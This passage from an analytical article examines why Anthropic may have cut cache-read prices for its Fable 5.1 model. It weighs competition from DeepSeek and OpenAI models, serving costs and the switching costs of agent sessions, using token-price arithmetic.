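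Low-cost open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were already popular before September. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Flash ranked first on OpenRouter in the last week of May, with 3.43 trillion tokens. Anthropic's later cut can't have caused that ranking, but competition from low-cost models could have contributed to the cut.

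A ranking by tokens exaggerates the cheap models' share of spending. If 90% of those 3.43 trillion tokens were cache reads and the rest were new input, they would have cost about $57,000 at the rates DeepSeek listed after its spring cuts, and about $4.2 million on Fable 5.1. Many of them probably came from work that nobody would have paid Fable's prices to do, so V4-Flash's lead doesn't show how many customers Anthropic was losing.

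### Why Anthropic may have cut this price

Several commercial motives are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that customers had complained about price, and they could all have played a part.

The most obvious explanation for the cache cut is pressure from cheaper rivals. With both models at max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, and its prices were 60% lower. Willison had already credited Sol for Anthropic keeping Fable 5 in its subscriptions, but the idea that Sol also prompted the cache cut is a further inference. Some of the pressure came from Anthropic's own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which scored about 5% lower but cost $4,970 for a full run of the index, compared with $9,940 for Fable 5.

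But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic cut the price of cache reads in particular. At the time, cache reads on the leading American models all cost at least 10% of the input price, and DeepSeek was raising its prices. Anthropic could have attracted more attention by lowering its input and output prices, which most customers compare.

Cutting only the cache price concentrated the discount on agents. If Anthropic had taken 25% off every price, Fable 5.1 would have cost $7.50 for input and $37.50 for output, and every customer would have saved 25%. With the cache cut, the typical workload in Anthropic's estimate also saved 25%, but a highly agentic one saved 45% and a customer asking short questions saved nothing. Anthropic gave the largest savings to customers with large bills and good reason to compare suppliers, while keeping the full price for everyone else. Cognition makes part of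 this argument when it says that agents that rely heavily on cached tokens gain the most. Anthropic may have intended to protect its headline price, but this is an inference, and the 20% cut to that price in November suggests that any such aim was temporary.

OpenAI kept cache reads at 10% for GPT-6 Astra and instead promoted the model as needing fewer tokens and retries, which would lower the cost per task without a change in token prices.

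Lower serving costs may also explain the cut, but rivals' prices are weak evidence for this. OpenAI and Google both settled on exactly 5% for models of very different sizes, which looks more like a pricing convention than a calculation of costs. DeepSeek's low prices aren't a reliable guide to costs either. TechNews quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company subsidizes usage to build an ecosystem, although the article's figures for V4's prices don't match DeepSeek's own.

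Finally, cheap reads give customers a reason to stay with one model during a long session. Suppose an agent with 200,000 tokens of context moves to GPT-5.6 Sol, then adds 1,500 tokens and writes 500 on each turn. Storing the context again costs $1.00. If both models use the same number of tokens, a switch from Fable 5 would pay for itself in about seven turns, but a switch from Fable 5.1 never would, because each turn costs slightly more on Sol. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have described this as a goal. The advantage didn't last, because by September 27 GPT-6 Sol was cheap enough that switching to it from Fable 5.1 would pay for itself in about 11 turns.

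The effect also ends with the session. A customer can start the next task on any model, and DeepSeek makes switching easier by accepting requests in Anthropic's format.
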